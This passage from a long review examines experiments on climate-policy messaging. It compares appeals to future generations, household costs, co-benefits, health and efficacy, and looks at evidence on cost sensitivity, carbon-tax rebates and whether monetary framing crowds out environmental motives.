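The strongest claims for appeals to the next generation come from the Potential Energy Coalition, a non-profit that runs climate campaigns. It surveyed 57,968 people in 23 countries between June and August 2023, with more than 2,000 in each country, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. Participants were members of online panels who chose to take part. Potential Energy designed and analysed the survey with partners that included Yale University's climate communication programme, according to Hadwen's (2023) *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition*.

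The survey included a randomised experiment in which some participants read one of several arguments for climate action and a control group read none. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports the average increase in the share of participants who strongly supported government action (5 on a scale from 1 to 5).

| Argument | Increase in strong support |
|---|---|
| Urgent action for future generations | 11 points |
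| Making polluters accountable | 7 points |
| Progress on climate change | 3 points |

The argument about future generations came first in every country. It also ranked above arguments about economic opportunity, injustice, health and extreme weather, according to the passage of the report that Health Policy Watch quotes. The same argument is very unlikely to have come first in 23 countries by chance, but a single country's result is not very reliable. If five arguments and a control group shared 2,500 people equally, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

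Press coverage gave more prominence to another number. Gizmodo reported that generational messages were "12 times more effective" than alternatives such as job opportunities. According to the research summary quoted in National Observer (2024), however, protecting the planet for the next generation was 12 times more popular than creating jobs as a reason for action. That figure measures which reason people prefer to give. In the experiment, the strongest argument in the table was less than four times as effective as the weakest.

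About 71 percent of all respondents already supported immediate government action, so much of the 11-point gain could have come from mild supporters becoming enthusiastic. That shift is useful to a movement that needs volunteers, but it doesn't add votes. The question was also about government action in general, with no mention of cost, so the gain may not carry over to costly policies.

Potential Energy produces messages for a living, so it has an interest in showing that they work. It has less obvious reason to favour one message over another, so its comparisons between messages are more trustworthy than its claims about how well they work overall. The argument about future generations also stressed urgency, with the slogan "later is too late", so the experiment can't separate their effects.

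The group's newer research leaves it unclear whether the argument that came first in 2023 would still do so. The study, which the Rockefeller Foundation publicised in June 2026, tested 11 arguments on about 41,100 people in six rich countries, including a control group. None of the arguments was mainly about future generations, although one about protecting nature mentioned them. Arguments about health and an overheating planet did well, and in France the health argument raised support by 15 points.

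The message "Protect What You Love for Future Generations" appeared only in a separate test, where participants chose between a climate message and an opposing one about higher bills for families. In Canada 62 percent chose the future generations message, the highest figure for any message in any country. In Britain a message about energy security did better than this one. Like a MaxDiff ranking, these choices only show which message people prefer, although here the climate message at least faced an opposing one. Potential Energy Coalition has since changed its advice. Its *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) recommends less moralising and more emphasis on costs that people already feel.

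### Whose grandchildren?

Even if a message about the next generation clearly succeeds, that might not show that appeals to humanity's future work. Jessica Lu, a manager at Potential Energy, told Health Policy Watch that the successful message was about "the urgency to act for our kids, for what we love". Like "Protect your grandchildren", that message may work through family loyalty alone. If so, its success is little evidence that people will make sacrifices for strangers.

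The difference between concern for one's own family and concern for future people in general matters when the main harms would fall on people in other countries or on generations too remote to picture as family. It may not matter to a minister who only wants the fuel tax to pass. Family loyalty can also lead to other solutions. A grandfather worried about his grandchildren could support the tax, but he could also leave them more money or a house on higher ground.

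An experiment could separate the motives by changing only the beneficiaries in a message, from "your grandchildren" to "children born in your country in 2100" and "children born in Bangladesh in 2100". If support fell sharply when the message no longer mentioned the listener's family, family loyalty would explain most of the support for the grandchildren version. Researchers could also move the date to 2300, since nobody expects to know relatives born then. They could compare parents with people who have no children, but childless people may have nieces and nephews, and the two groups differ in age and many other ways.

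The letters from 2050 come closest to such a test. If family loyalty were what persuaded parents, the letter from their own child should have worked better than the stranger's, but it didn't. However, neither letter increased support for the policies, so comparing them can't show which motive makes a message succeed. In the survey of 245 people that preceded Zaval and colleagues' experiment, participants who cared more about their legacy were more willing to act for the environment, even after the researchers controlled for whether they had children. This is a small hint against family loyalty as the explanation.

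## Tests that set the appeals against each other

Most of the experiments so far tested the appeals separately, which makes their results hard to compare. Three larger studies tested several kinds of appeal side by side and asked everyone the same questions afterwards.

### Message features in five countries

*Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies* (Dasandi, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment run in October 2020 with 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment varied four attributes of a message about climate change, whereas most conjoint experiments on this subject vary the features of a policy.

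| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Valence | Opportunity, threat |
| Theme | Environment, health, economy, migration |
| Scale | You personally, your community, your country, the world |
| Time | Now, 2030, 2050 |

These values combine into 96 different messages. One might call climate change the greatest threat to health, give an example, and end by saying that things will get worse for the reader personally by 2030. Each respondent saw five random pairs and, for each pair, picked the message that would make them more likely to support climate policies.

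The results are marginal means, so a feature that makes no difference scores about 50 percent. In the table, a plus sign means people chose messages with the feature significantly more than half the time, a minus sign means significantly less, and a zero means the difference from half could be due to chance.

| Feature | China | Germany | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | + | − | 0 | + | + |
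| Environment | + | + | + | + | + |
| Health | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| Economy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Migration | − | − | − | − | − |
| The world | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| You personally | 0 | − | − | − | 0 |
| Now | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| 2050 | 0 | − | − | − | − |

Advice to make climate change feel closer usually recommends describing harm that is both sooner and nearer to the listener. In this experiment, those two changes had opposite effects. In most countries, people preferred messages about the present to messages about 2050, but they also preferred messages about the world to messages about themselves. The most attractive beneficiary was therefore everyone now alive, represented in the model by o and its weight a. An appeal on their behalf is neither a self-interest appeal nor an appeal to future generations. The experiment is less informative about future generations, because many respondents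 could expect to be alive in 2050.

The economic theme had no clear effect in any country. Dasandi and colleagues suggest that it may attract some people and remind others of what climate policies will cost. In the model, such a message would raise both k and c.

The health messages included both threats and opportunities, and the theme's score averages the two, so the good results for health don't show that people liked co-benefits. Each combination of theme and valence (threat or opportunity) also had its own example, so health may have done well partly because its examples were better.

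People who were not concerned about climate change made up 25 percent of the American sample and less than 17 percent of the others. Most message features made no difference to them, but messages about opportunities or health did better and messages about migration did worse. In the United States, this group was less likely to choose messages about the environment and more likely to choose ones about the economy, so the average result for economic messages understates their appeal to this group.

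The study's main weakness is that respondents judged which message would persuade them, as in a MaxDiff exercise. Even a person who opposed every climate policy had to choose a message from each pair. Results were similar when Dasandi and colleagues excluded respondents who were unwilling to pay anything for climate policies, but that doesn't show that any message changed anyone's mind. Respondents could also have preferred global messages because they were reluctant to say that their own benefit is what matters. They also answered during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made health more prominent than usual.

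### Belief, policy support and trees in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to either one of 11 messages proposed by behavioural scientists or a passage from a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, including higher carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

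The last outcome was a task that required effort. Participants could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight pages.

Two of the messages are directly relevant to the choice between appeals. One tried to make climate change feel less psychologically distant, which makes it the closest to a self-interest appeal. The other asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation.

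| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect | 94% credible region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Reducing psychological distance | +2.3 points | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future generation | +2.6 points | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Willingness to share the fact | Arousing negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points | 9.8 to 14.6 |
| Trees planted | None | No increase | – |

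A credible region is a range that, given the statistical model, has the stated chance of containing the true effect. The distance message and the letter therefore both had real but small effects. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for an increase. The effects were mostly limited to non-sceptics. The 2.6 points are points on the response scale, not a percentage-point increase in the share of supporters.

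The results are consistent with the earlier evidence that making a danger feel close increases belief and concern more than it increases policy support. They can't show which of the two messages is stronger overall, because the figures 2.3 and 2.6 are for different outcomes.

Four messages reduced tree planting: the letter, the distance message, one that aroused negative emotions, and one that invited people to work together. Vlasceanu and colleagues note that these messages also took the longest, and suggest that participants had limited time for the survey.

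Suppose someone has set aside 15 minutes, the other questions take eight, and each page of the tree task takes one minute. She has time for six pages after a one-minute message but only two after a five-minute letter, even if writing the letter has made her care more about the climate.

The researchers tested this explanation by adjusting for the time participants spent on each message. After the adjustment, five messages appeared to increase tree planting, including appeals to moral purity, patriotism and the scientific consensus. The letter and the distance message were not among the five, and some negative effects remained. The adjustment is also open to doubt, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the time participants spent on them. Slow participants may be more interested than fast ones, or more easily distracted.

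Lack of time is therefore probably part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. People who have just told a child living in the future how much they do for the planet might also feel they have done their share. Donations would be a fairer test than trees, because giving ten dollars takes no longer than giving one.

### Household costs, co-benefits and the letter in the United States

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the appeals directly against each other, and their outcomes included donations. They assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 messages, four of which are most relevant here, or to a four-minute video about tying knots. The letter was the benchmark because it had done well in the 63-country study.

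| Message | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Co-benefits | Read a Twitter feed about benefits such as jobs, cheaper energy and cleaner air, then described benefits they had experienced or could imagine |
| Health threat | Watched a video about climate change as a danger to health, answered true-or-false questions and read about deaths from fossil fuels |
| Household costs | Took a quiz on how climate change affects expenses such as energy and childcare, then wrote about the effect that would disrupt their own lives most |
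| Letter | Spent three minutes writing to a child now under five, who would read the letter as an adult in 2055 |

In the model, the co-benefits message should raise k, the household costs message should raise s, and the letter should raise b. The health message should raise both s and o. The letter also drew on the legacy motive by asking people how they wanted future generations to remember them.

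The researchers combined the outcomes into four scores:

- Public awareness covered signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, talking about climate change and attending a march.
- Political advocacy covered signing a petition, writing to a representative, and supporting climate-friendly campaigns and candidates.
- Financial advocacy covered a real donation and a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.
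- Lifestyle covered commitments to fly less and eat less red meat.

Most of these were promises, although the researchers did deliver the letters to representatives. They put every item on the same scale and averaged the items in each group, so an effect of 10 percentage points is a tenth of the scale.

The estimates below come from the study's supplement, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*, by Goldwert and Vlasceanu. Each is the difference, in percentage points, from the control group, and an asterisk marks those that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. The last two rows show the messages that led on three of the four scores.

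| Message | Public awareness | Political | Financial | Lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-benefits | +1.9 | +0.7 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Health threat | +4.8* | +1.7 | +3.5 | +5.0* |
| Household costs | +6.6* | +5.0* | +4.0* | +6.0* |
| Letter | +3.4 | +1.4 | +5.6* | +4.8* |
| Efficacy and emotional benefits | +9.7* | +6.2* | +5.7* | +5.1* |
| Purity | +7.6* | +5.3* | +6.3* | +3.9 |

The researchers corrected for 68 comparisons (17 messages on four scores) using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The tests already allowed for comparing 17 messages with the same control group, so this second correction set a strict standard. The letter's effect on public awareness and the health threat's effect on financial advocacy narrowly failed to meet it. The researchers also shrank the estimates to allow for the winner's curse,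 the tendency of the largest estimates to be too high. The estimates changed little, with the largest falling from 9.7 to 9.5 points.

The co-benefits message had no detectable effect on any score. This matches Bernauer and McGrath's null result, but the experiment was larger and asked people to do more than express an opinion. Participants who read about co-benefits were slightly less willing than the control group to eat less red meat, by 4 points before any correction for multiple tests.

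The household costs message did better than the control on all four scores. Both messages dealt with people's own money and health, so a general preference for selfish or unselfish reasons can't explain the difference between them. People may respond more to losses from climate change than to gains from preventing it. Or they may have learned something from the quiz, which showed them straight away whether each answer was right, while the Twitter feed repeated arguments they may have heard before.

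The quiz also had an advantage unrelated to household costs. It ended with a list of actions people could take, described as effective, and a question about how they might get involved. The list included eating less meat. That may be why the message had the largest effect on the lifestyle score, half of which was a promise to eat less red meat.

This message succeeded even though "you personally" was an unattractive phrase in the five-country conjoint. The difference may be that the quiz gave details about bills and childcare, whereas the phrase only changed the last sentence of a short statement. Walker and colleagues' studies in England suggested that people need to believe in a personal benefit before it can affect their views, and something similar may apply to personal harm.

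The purity message described America's national parks as sacred places that pollution was defiling, and invited disgust. It appealed to neither self-interest nor humanity's future. It had the largest effect on financial advocacy among Republicans, at 7 points, while most other messages had little effect on them. Among Democrats, the letter had the largest effect, also 7 points.

### How dropout changes the ranking

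Of the 31,324 people in the analysis, only 21,256 answered all the outcome questions. Nearly a third of those assigned to write the letter left before finishing it, and only 58 percent of that group answered all the outcome questions, compared with 61 percent of the control group and 74 percent of the household costs group. Groups that were similar at the start may therefore have differed by the time they reached the questions.

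Further analyses in the supplement give different results for the letter. One adjusts for participants' party, age, income and other characteristics. Another calculates upper and lower bounds for the effect, in case the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

| Score and message | Main estimate | Adjusted for characteristics | Bounds for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness: household costs | +6.6 | +4 | −3 to +11 |
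| Public awareness: letter | +3.4 | +6 | +6 |
| Public awareness: efficacy | +9.7 | +7 | +1 to +15 |
| Political: household costs | +5.0 | +2 | −6 to +11 |
| Political: letter | +1.4 | +3 | +3 |
| Political: efficacy | +6.2 | +3 | −5 to +12 |

The household-costs message did better than the letter in the main analysis, but the letter did better in the adjusted analysis. This may be because the main analysis counts participants who left before the petition as refusing to sign it, so a message would score higher just by keeping people in the survey. The adjusted analysis probably excludes many of those who left, because it can only include people whose characteristics were recorded.

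The bounds for the letter are narrow because its dropout rate was close to the control group's. But this kind of bound assumes that a message doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. That is doubtful here, because the letter may have driven away people who dislike writing, while the knot video drove away people who were bored. The two groups could then have lost similar numbers of different people.

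The household costs message's effects on public awareness and political advocacy seem less robust to these checks than Goldwert and colleagues say, because the bounds for both include zero. The adjusted effect on political advocacy was also not significant. The efficacy message's effect on public awareness is better supported, but its effect on political advocacy falls from 6 points to about 3 after the adjustment.

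### Why the efficacy message did well

People who received the efficacy message were first asked whether sharing a video, writing to an elected official, donating and joining a march could help fight climate change. They were then told that these actions do help, and were given examples. One was the Sunrise Movement, a campaign group credited in the message with advancing climate policy through the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Finally, they were told that taking part makes people happier and leads to strong friendships, and were asked to remember or imagine making such a friend.

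The researchers ran a follow-up experiment with 1,986 Americans to separate these ingredients. The table gives the differences from a control group in percentage points, some calculated from the reported comparisons. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Version of the message | Willingness to join a march | Willingness to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | +2.0 | +4.3* |
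| Emotional benefits only | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Both, without writing | +8.5* | +7.7* |
| Both, with writing | +7.3* | +7.0* |

Efficacy beliefs seem to matter, but appealing to them worked best when combined with the promise of friendship and happiness. In the main experiment, a different message explained how individual actions lead to social change without making that promise. It raised public awareness by 5 points, but political advocacy by only 2.3 points, an effect that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Changes in efficacy beliefs statistically accounted for much of the winning message's effect, although this analysis relies on correlations.

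This success is only partly relevant to costly policies. The message recommended the same kinds of action that the researchers then invited people to take, which gave it an advantage over messages about household bills or the next generation. It also encouraged people to believe that taking part is effective, whereas p in the model is the chance that a policy such as a fuel tax will work. Someone can believe that marches influence governments and still doubt that the tax would reduce emissions.

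The emotional part also appealed to self-interest, but the benefits it described, such as new friends, came from joining a movement and not from the policy. A minister can't promise drivers the same benefits for paying more for petrol.

Explaining a policy can evidently win people's approval without making them campaign for it. Another of the 17 messages was a video about climate policies, based on the one that had increased support for a carbon tax in the 20-country survey. In the megastudy it raised political advocacy by only 0.3 points. The original video also had no effect on donations or petitions.

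### Which appeal does better on which outcome

The letter had the largest effect on policy support of the 11 messages in the 63-country study, and that effect was clearly greater than zero. The American megastudy can't confirm this, because it asked people to campaign, donate and change their habits but not whether they would accept a carbon tax. The message that reduced psychological distance had the largest effect on belief in climate change.

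The letter and the household costs message differ too little on financial advocacy and lifestyle to show which works better. The letter is ahead by 1.6 points on financial advocacy and behind by 1.2 on lifestyle, while the margin of error for such comparisons is roughly 2 to 3 points, based on the standard errors. The household costs message has a larger lead on public awareness and political advocacy in the main analysis, but the letter is ahead on both after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

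The evidence that either of these messages did better than the co-benefits message is stronger. The letter outperformed co-benefits by 4.2 points on financial advocacy and 6.2 on lifestyle, and the household costs message outperformed it by 7.4 points on lifestyle. These differences exceed the margin of error, although the calculation doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

Even the leading messages are hard to rank. Goldwert and Vlasceanu compared the top three on each of four scores and found only one significant difference, which was that the efficacy message did better than the household costs message on public awareness. On the other three scores, the order of the top three could be due to chance, and efficacy and purity were not clearly different on any score.

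It is also unclear how long any of these effects last. The researchers contacted participants again after two weeks, but only about a quarter replied. The follow-up found no significant effects, but with so few replies it could easily have missed them.

### Writing a letter and reading a paragraph

The letter also differed from most campaign messages in that people had to write it themselves. Someone reading a paragraph about 2100 can ignore another person's reasons, but someone writing to a child has to find her own and will presumably choose ones she believes. She also describes what she has done for the planet and what she intends to do, which may make it awkward to refuse the next request.

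The experiment with AI-written letters from 2050 suggests that this matters. Reading the letters did not make parents more supportive of climate policies, whereas people who wrote to the future in the 63-country study became slightly more supportive. The comparison is rough because the readers' control group had also read about 2050, while the writers' control group had read an unrelated literary passage.

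Writing can't fully explain the result, because participants in the co-benefits group also wrote about their own experiences, with no detectable effect. In the follow-up experiment, the efficacy message worked about as well without its writing task. The topic may therefore matter more than the act of writing.

Writing also uses up effort. In the American megastudy, people who had written to a child were less likely than the control group to write to their representative (about 37 percent against 41), but more likely to sign a petition. This looks like the result with the trees, where the letter did worst on a task that needed time. The lower rate of writing to representatives also helps explain why the letter to a child scored low for political advocacy in the main analysis, which combined that outcome with the petition. Willingness to act fell during the survey in any case, by about 9 points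 between the first and eighth pages of outcomes, and it fell faster for donating and writing letters.

A fairer test would use the same tasks for both appeals. One group could write to a child in 2055 and another could write about what climate change will cost their own household, while two more groups read short texts on the same subjects. Control groups would write or read about something unrelated. If both writing groups were more willing to accept costly measures than both reading groups, the task would matter more than the appeal.

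A minister defending a fuel tax would find the experiment's reading groups more useful, because she can print a paragraph about 2055 on a leaflet but can't make drivers spend three minutes writing to a child. Nearly a third of the people in the megastudy's letter group left the survey before finishing that part.

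## From agreeing to accepting a cost

Most of the messages discussed so far asked people to support climate action without telling them what it would cost. But drivers will learn what a fuel tax costs them, whether from the government, its opponents or the price at the pump, and those who supported it in a survey may then change their minds. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) point out that polls overestimated support for carbon taxes that voters later rejected in Switzerland and Washington state.

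### How support falls as the price rises

Bechtel and Scheve (2012) measured this effect with a conjoint experiment in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*. In the summer of 2012, 8,500 adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared four pairs of international climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements varied at random in six ways, including the number of countries taking part, the penalty for missing targets, and the monthly cost to an average household, which ranged from the equivalent of 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the country's GDP.

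Cost mattered most. Respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement that cost 1 percent of GDP than one that cost 0.5 percent, and about 25 points less likely to choose one that cost 2 percent. Support fell roughly linearly, with no sudden drop within this range.

The table gives the results by country. Its last column multiplies the first two together.

| Country | Monthly household cost at 1% of GDP | Fall in support per extra 10 a month | Implied fall per extra 1% of GDP |
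|---|---|---|---|
| France | €56 | 2.7 points | 15 points |
| Germany | €77 | 1.9 points | 15 points |
| United Kingdom | £30 | 6.3 points | 19 points |
| United States | $107 | 1.7 points | 18 points |

The British seem far more sensitive to each extra pound than Americans are to each extra dollar, but the British survey used much smaller sums, since £30 was worth less than half of $107 at the time. When the cost doubled, people in both countries reacted about equally strongly. They may have been judging whether an agreement was expensive compared with the others in the survey, not whether they could afford it. If so, the figures are a poor guide to how many voters a tax of £10 a month would lose.

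Respondents also had to choose one of the options, so a fall of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 in 100 voters would change sides in a referendum.

Even so, wide participation could make up for a higher cost. Respondents were 9 points more likely to choose an agreement with 80 participating countries than one with 20, and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160. That is more than enough to offset a rise in cost from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP. In the model, wide participation should raise p, because a wider agreement has a better chance of limiting climate change. The results fit this explanation. Having 160 countries raised support by 20 points among people who already favoured international cooperation on emissions, and by about 9 points among those who did not. The first group also cared less about cost.

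Fairness may matter too, since people who reciprocated more in a small game about gift cards were almost twice as sensitive to participation. The study was published as *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). A minister has good reason to mention that 140 more countries have joined an agreement if they already have, though she can't recruit them with a speech.

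### Arguments for eating less meat and driving less

A good argument might win back some of the support that a higher price loses. Fesenfeld, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The role and limits of strategic framing for promoting sustainable consumption*, using measures people would notice in everyday life, such as higher taxes on meat or motor fuel. Their 9,750 participants lived in China, Germany and the United States, and the Chinese sample was mostly urban and relatively well off.

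Half the participants answered questions about meat and fish, and half about cars that run on fossil fuels. Each group read either an unrelated text or one of four arguments for consuming less. The arguments concerned the reader's health, the local environment, the global climate, and animals (farm animals in the meat version, wildlife in the car version). The health argument appealed to self-interest, and none of the four was mainly about future generations.

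Participants then rated their concern and support for policies with everyday costs. They also said how much more they would pay for meat or fuel if the government raised the tax on it, and how much they would cut their consumption. To make the payment question realistic, the survey showed them an average price and converted their answer into money.

The researchers analysed the results in two ways. The first was ordinary regression, which found these significant effects on policy support, in standard deviations:

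| Policies to reduce | China | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car use | None | Wildlife: 0.16 | None |
| Meat and fish consumption | All four texts: 0.19 to 0.37 | Animals: 0.18 | All except health: 0.19 to 0.21 |

The second, a stricter method called LASSOplus, shrinks weak or noisy estimates towards zero. It reduced all the effects on policy support and willingness to pay to zero. Fesenfeld and colleagues conclude that the effects in the table are probably false positives or too small to matter.

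That may be too pessimistic about meat. LASSOplus removes weak effects by design, even though they can be real. Nine of the 24 comparisons in the table were also significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But the comparisons aren't independent. All four Chinese texts were compared with the same control group, so if that group happened to contain unusually keen meat eaters, all four would look persuasive. The evidence on cars is more clearly discouraging, because only one of 12 comparisons was significant even under the more generous method.

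The health text had a more consistent effect, raising concern about meat and fish by about 0.2 standard deviations in all three countries, and this result survived the stricter analysis. But the extra concern did not robustly increase support for policies, willingness to pay or plans to eat less meat. In the 20-country survey, the video about climate impacts had a similar result.

Matching the argument to the reader made no difference either. People with more self-centred values did not respond better to the health text, and in Germany and the United States political ideology did not change the effects.

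### Comparing the effect of price with the effect of words

The two experiments used different scales, but their effects can be roughly compared because 10 percentage points is about 0.2 standard deviations when people split evenly between two options. Raising the cost of an agreement from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP therefore had a negative effect about as large as the positive effect of most of the successful meat texts, even on the more generous analysis. Raising it to 2 percent had an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, larger than any text's effect on policy support.

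The effect of an appeal can also be expressed in money. If a speech about clean air raised support by 4 percentage points, then on Bechtel and Scheve's figures an extra cost of $24 a month would cancel that gain in the United States, and about £6 a month would do so in Britain.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the importance of price. People in the conjoint saw two costs side by side, so the difference was easy to notice, while people in the framing experiment read only one text. The costs in a conjoint are also hypothetical, and researchers can make them as large as they like. Still, the contrast is big enough to suggest that a government will usually gain more support by making a measure cheaper or visibly more effective than by describing it better.

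Fesenfeld and colleagues suggest that words have so little effect here because most people already have firm views about what they eat and how they travel, and will weigh a new argument against what they already know. They also mention the low-cost hypothesis, according to which environmental attitudes predict behaviour less well as the behaviour becomes more expensive. Someone who cares about the climate may happily sort her rubbish but still drive to work. An appeal that strengthens her concern would then affect her sorting more than her driving.

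They recommend combining costly measures with others that compensate people or shift the cost to producers. This changes what the policy does, so the minister would have something new to announce.

### Rebates that people did not notice

Returning the revenue from a carbon tax to households is the most direct way to compensate them. Canada introduced a tax that did this in 2019, in provinces without an equivalent policy. About 80 percent of households there received more than they paid, which gave the appeal to self-interest an unusually strong factual basis.

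Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020, and 899 people answered all five surveys. Two of the provinces, Ontario and Saskatchewan, had the federal tax and rebate from the start. The rebate came as a credit on one adult's income tax return, which made it easy to overlook. Shortly after it arrived, only 55 percent of respondents in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess at its size was $149 in Ontario, where the true average was $217, and $268 in Saskatchewan, where the true average was $444 (all in Canadian dollars).

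Support barely moved in Ontario. In Saskatchewan it rose at first and then fell back, ending 5 points higher at 32 percent. Party loyalty affected support far more than the money did. By the last survey, 81 percent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13 percent of Conservatives.

The rebate may have won so few people over because many didn't know about it, so in late 2019 the researchers showed half of 605 respondents a mock-up of their own tax return with their true rebate on it. People's estimates of the rebate went up, but their support for the tax did not. In their abstract, Mildenberger and colleagues mention "potentially deleterious effects" on support in Canada, but the average fall was only 0.03 points on a four-point scale and could easily be due to chance. Belief that the rebate covered the cost of the tax did fall, especially among Conservatives,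 even though most of these people were in fact better off.

Oddly, people who had just learned that their rebate was larger than they thought became more convinced they were losing money. One possibility, which the study didn't test, is that the form reminded them of the tax as well as the rebate. In the model, that reminder would have raised both k and c, and for Conservatives c may have risen more.

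Switzerland has paid a similar rebate since 2008, as a discount on health insurance. In 2019 it was worth 5.35 francs a month to every resident. In a survey of 1,050 people that December, 85 percent did not know they received it. The researchers asked half the sample to fetch their insurance papers and look for the discount, and then showed them an example with the amount highlighted. This raised support for the existing scheme by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but had no detectable effect on support for a higher tax, even one that would add only 0.03 francs to a litre of heating oil.

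The Swiss result shows that approving of a measure is different from accepting a further cost. People liked the scheme more once they knew they gained from it, but they didn't conclude that a larger version would be better for them.

A more visible payment might work better. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a Canadian research organisation, noted in a post on the study that the government planned to send the rebate as a cheque. Receiving a $200 cheque four times a year might affect people in a way that seeing the rebate once on a tax form doesn't. The experiments can't show whether it would, because they tested the effect of information about a rebate, not of receiving one.

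### Whether appeals to money weaken other motives

If people often overlook a personal gain, campaigners may want to advertise it more prominently. But this could crowd out unselfish motives and reduce support among people who would have accepted the cost for those reasons.

Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Advertising Energy Saving Programs*, cite a Swiss example. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found in 1997 that 50.8 percent of people supported proposals for a nuclear waste store nearby, but only 24.6 percent did when the proposal included compensation. This is close to the central question of the debate because it concerns public acceptance of a burden. But the offer of money could also have made the waste seem more dangerous, in which case support fell because people became more alarmed rather than more selfish. A payment is also part of the policy, whereas a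 speech about clean air only draws attention to something the policy already does.

Schwartz and colleagues studied that second situation. Saving electricity always saves money, so an advertisement can mention the money or leave it out without changing the offer. The researchers showed 1,172 Americans an advertisement for an energy-saving programme that promised to cut their electricity bill, their environmental impact or both by 5 percent. Participants then rated how likely they were to enrol and explained why.

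| Advertisement | Willingness to enrol (1 to 8) | Gave an environmental reason | Gave a monetary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 6.16 | 24.2% | 41.3% |
| Money | 5.74 | 12.2% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.89 | 16.7% | 43.5% |

People were most willing to enrol when the advertisement did not mention money. They thought about their bills equally often in all three groups, presumably because they already knew that using less electricity saves money. But they thought about the environment much less when the advertisement also mentioned money. The differences in willingness appeared among liberals and moderates. Conservatives responded similarly to all three versions, but the study included only 232 of them and could have missed a modest effect.

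The environmental advertisement may have added a motive without the monetary one taking any away, so comparing the two doesn't by itself demonstrate crowding out. A supplementary test with 235 people supports this explanation: an advertisement that just said "save energy" worked about as well as the one about money. The group that read both reasons provides better evidence of crowding out. They were slightly less willing to enrol than people who read only the environmental argument, by 0.27 points on an eight-point scale, even though they were offered an extra benefit.

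In another set of studies, an appeal to money did worse than giving no reason. Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013) argue in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning* that people like to think of themselves as green and dislike thinking of themselves as greedy. In an online survey, 98 drivers imagined following a sign to check their tyre pressure, which saves a little fuel, either to save money or to protect the environment. Those with the environmental sign expected to feel slightly better about doing so (5.66 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), a difference just short of statistical significance.

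The researchers then put up signs at a petrol station in Blacksburg, Virginia, offering coupons for a free tyre check. They varied the sign beside the pumps over 22 days, and customers took 23 coupons in total.

| Sign | Coupons taken | Estimated share of customers who noticed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | 8.7% |
| No reason | 7 | 5.5% |
| Safety | 5 | 4.0% |
| Money | 0 | 0% |

The money sign did significantly worse than the environmental sign and the sign with no reason. But the numbers are tiny. If four customers had taken a coupon under the money sign, its result would have been close to the safety sign's. The safety sign also appealed to self-interest, and it did not differ significantly from any other sign. So if the result generalizes at all, it applies to small savings of money rather than to self-interest as a whole. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggest that money may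 persuade better when the savings are large and people don't know about them, as with home insulation.

Crowding out could also affect what people do next. *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour*, by Evans, Maio and colleagues, gave people reasons for sharing cars and then looked at their recycling. In Cardiff University's announcement of the study, the researchers say that positive spillover, where one green action makes another more likely, may occur "only when environmental reasons alone are made salient". Saving money is a reason to share a car but not to recycle, whereas protecting the environment is a reason to do both. On this account, mentioning money could prevent spillover by stopping people from seeing what the two actions have in common, without making them more selfish.

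People's reasons for accepting a measure might matter for a government that needs support for many measures over many years. A driver who accepts a fuel tax because of the climate already has a reason to accept a tax on flights, while one who accepts it for the sake of her lungs has no particular reason to do so.

However, these three studies examined tyre checks, recycling and electricity programmes, which are private choices that require little sacrifice, rather than voting or public policy. A person may refuse a coupon because taking it would make her look stingy, but supporting a tax that also cleans the air would not have that effect. Even for private behaviour, Steinhorst and Klöckner (2018), in *Effects of Monetary Versus Environmental Information Framing*, considered it unclear whether monetary incentives undermine people's inner motivation to protect the environment. In the American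 megastudy, a quiz about what climate change costs households increased several measures of willingness to act. Advocates have reason to test messages that mention money before using them, especially with audiences that already care about the environment, but not to assume that they will backfire.

### The Common Cause argument

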